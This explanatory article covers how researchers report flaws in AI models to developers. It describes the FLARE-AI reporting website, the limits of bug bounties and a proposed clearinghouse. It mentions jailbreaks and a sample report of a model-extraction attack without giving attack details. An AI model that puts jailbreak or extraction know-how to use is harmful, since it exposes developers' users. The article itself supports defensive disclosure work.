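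The person who found the flaw is therefore left to tell the others. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute says this person typically isn't checking every developer's products for the same weakness (Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). Even someone who knows whom to tell has to fill in many different forms. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

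Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the non-disclosure agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties don't clearly allow a participant to tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on that developer's model. A researcher who wants to warn everyone may have to give up the reward.

She also has to decide how long to wait before publishing. If each of five developers has an 80% chance of fixing the flaw within a month (an invented figure), the chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A one-month deadline would therefore usually expose at least one developer's users, while waiting for every developer to fix the flaw would usually delay publication beyond a month.

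Longpre and other researchers proposed a plan for these problems in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). As Stanford HAI describes it, the plan includes a standard report form with rules for good-faith testing, protection from lawsuits and account bans, and a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would pass reports between companies and track what developers did about them. The proposal covers biased and false answers as well as security flaws, a much wider range than most bounties accept.

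### What FLARE-AI does

FLARE-AI, which the researchers released in July 2026, turns the standard form into a working website. Users first report whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs them to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report. The other answers determine which questions come next.

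Users must fill in only six fields but can fill in up to 30. A sample report in the paper describes an attack that recovered part of two older OpenAI models through the company's public interface. It names the affected system, rates the severity as high, outlines how to repeat the attack, identifies who could be harmed, and gives the reporter's plan to publish within 30 days. The publication plan helps the people who sort reports, because a flaw that is about to become public needs attention first. Among the 12 existing systems, only Google and the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated software repairs since 1988, asked about publication plans on their forms.

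The user then chooses who receives the report. FLARE-AI suggests developers, security agencies and incident databases that match the report, and produces a file that their software can read. By default it doesn't store the report, so there is no central collection of unfixed flaws for an attacker to steal. The user can also download the file and send it herself.

In the summer of 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Security researchers among them used early versions of a reporting form to report real flaws they had already found. They complained about ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, and the designers fixed both. The designers also changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the old wording seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing.

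These sessions improved the form, but they don't show that it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The paper leaves that to future research. When Zhu and colleagues announced the release, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that sent reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Several developers, including Anthropic and Google, had advised on the design, which is a much smaller commitment than promising to act on the reports.

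FLARE-AI also isn't a way to comply with the law, because it doesn't format reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. It sends reports without checking them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would also rate each jailbreak, set a deadline for repairs, pay the finder from a fund supported by developers, and publish how long each company took.

### Attackers, bad reports and lawsuits

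If flaws are shared more widely, attackers may learn of them. Finders of ordinary software flaws usually deal with this by keeping them secret for a limited period, and Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure made companies release fixes sooner. Temporary secrecy is a less convincing safeguard for dangerous jailbreaks. If a technique also works on a model whose weights anyone can download, no developer can repair the copies people already have, however long the finder waits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. That seems a sensible compromise, since customers and legislators mainly need to know that a jailbreak existed and how long it lasted.

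Bad reports may be a bigger practical problem. A form that sends each report to a dozen organisations can send them false reports too, and curl's experience shows how quickly AI can produce those. Suppose that users send 100 reports to 12 developers each, that ten are valid, and that each takes an hour to check. If every developer checks every report, they spend 1,200 hours in total. If a clearinghouse checks the reports first and forwards only the ten valid ones, which each developer then checks on its own model, the total falls to 220 hours. This is the best argument for a clearinghouse over a simple routing tool, although somebody would have to pay for its 100 hours of work and trust its judgement.

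FLARE-AI's designers hope that better-organised reports will be quicker to check. That is probably true of reports from honest people, but a language model can fill in 30 fields as easily as six. Some of the security researchers they consulted warned that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software that compares the meaning of reports instead of their exact wording.

Developers may also fear that a report will be used against them in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this fear is one reason developers leave reports unanswered, and quote legal scholars' warning that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A small, overworked safety team would explain the lack of response just as well. Developers do care about liability, however. In April 2026, OpenAI testified for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass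 harm, though it later withdrew its support.

Ignoring a report is a poor defence, because the sender keeps a dated copy. A developer that replied, investigated and fixed the flaw would have much better evidence that it had taken reasonable care. The EU code states that a company doesn't admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident, but a court hearing a victim's lawsuit wouldn't have to accept that, and the statement doesn't cover reports that researchers send to developers. Legislators could go further by barring plaintiffs from using a prompt repair as evidence of fault, as American courts already do for many repairs made after an accident.
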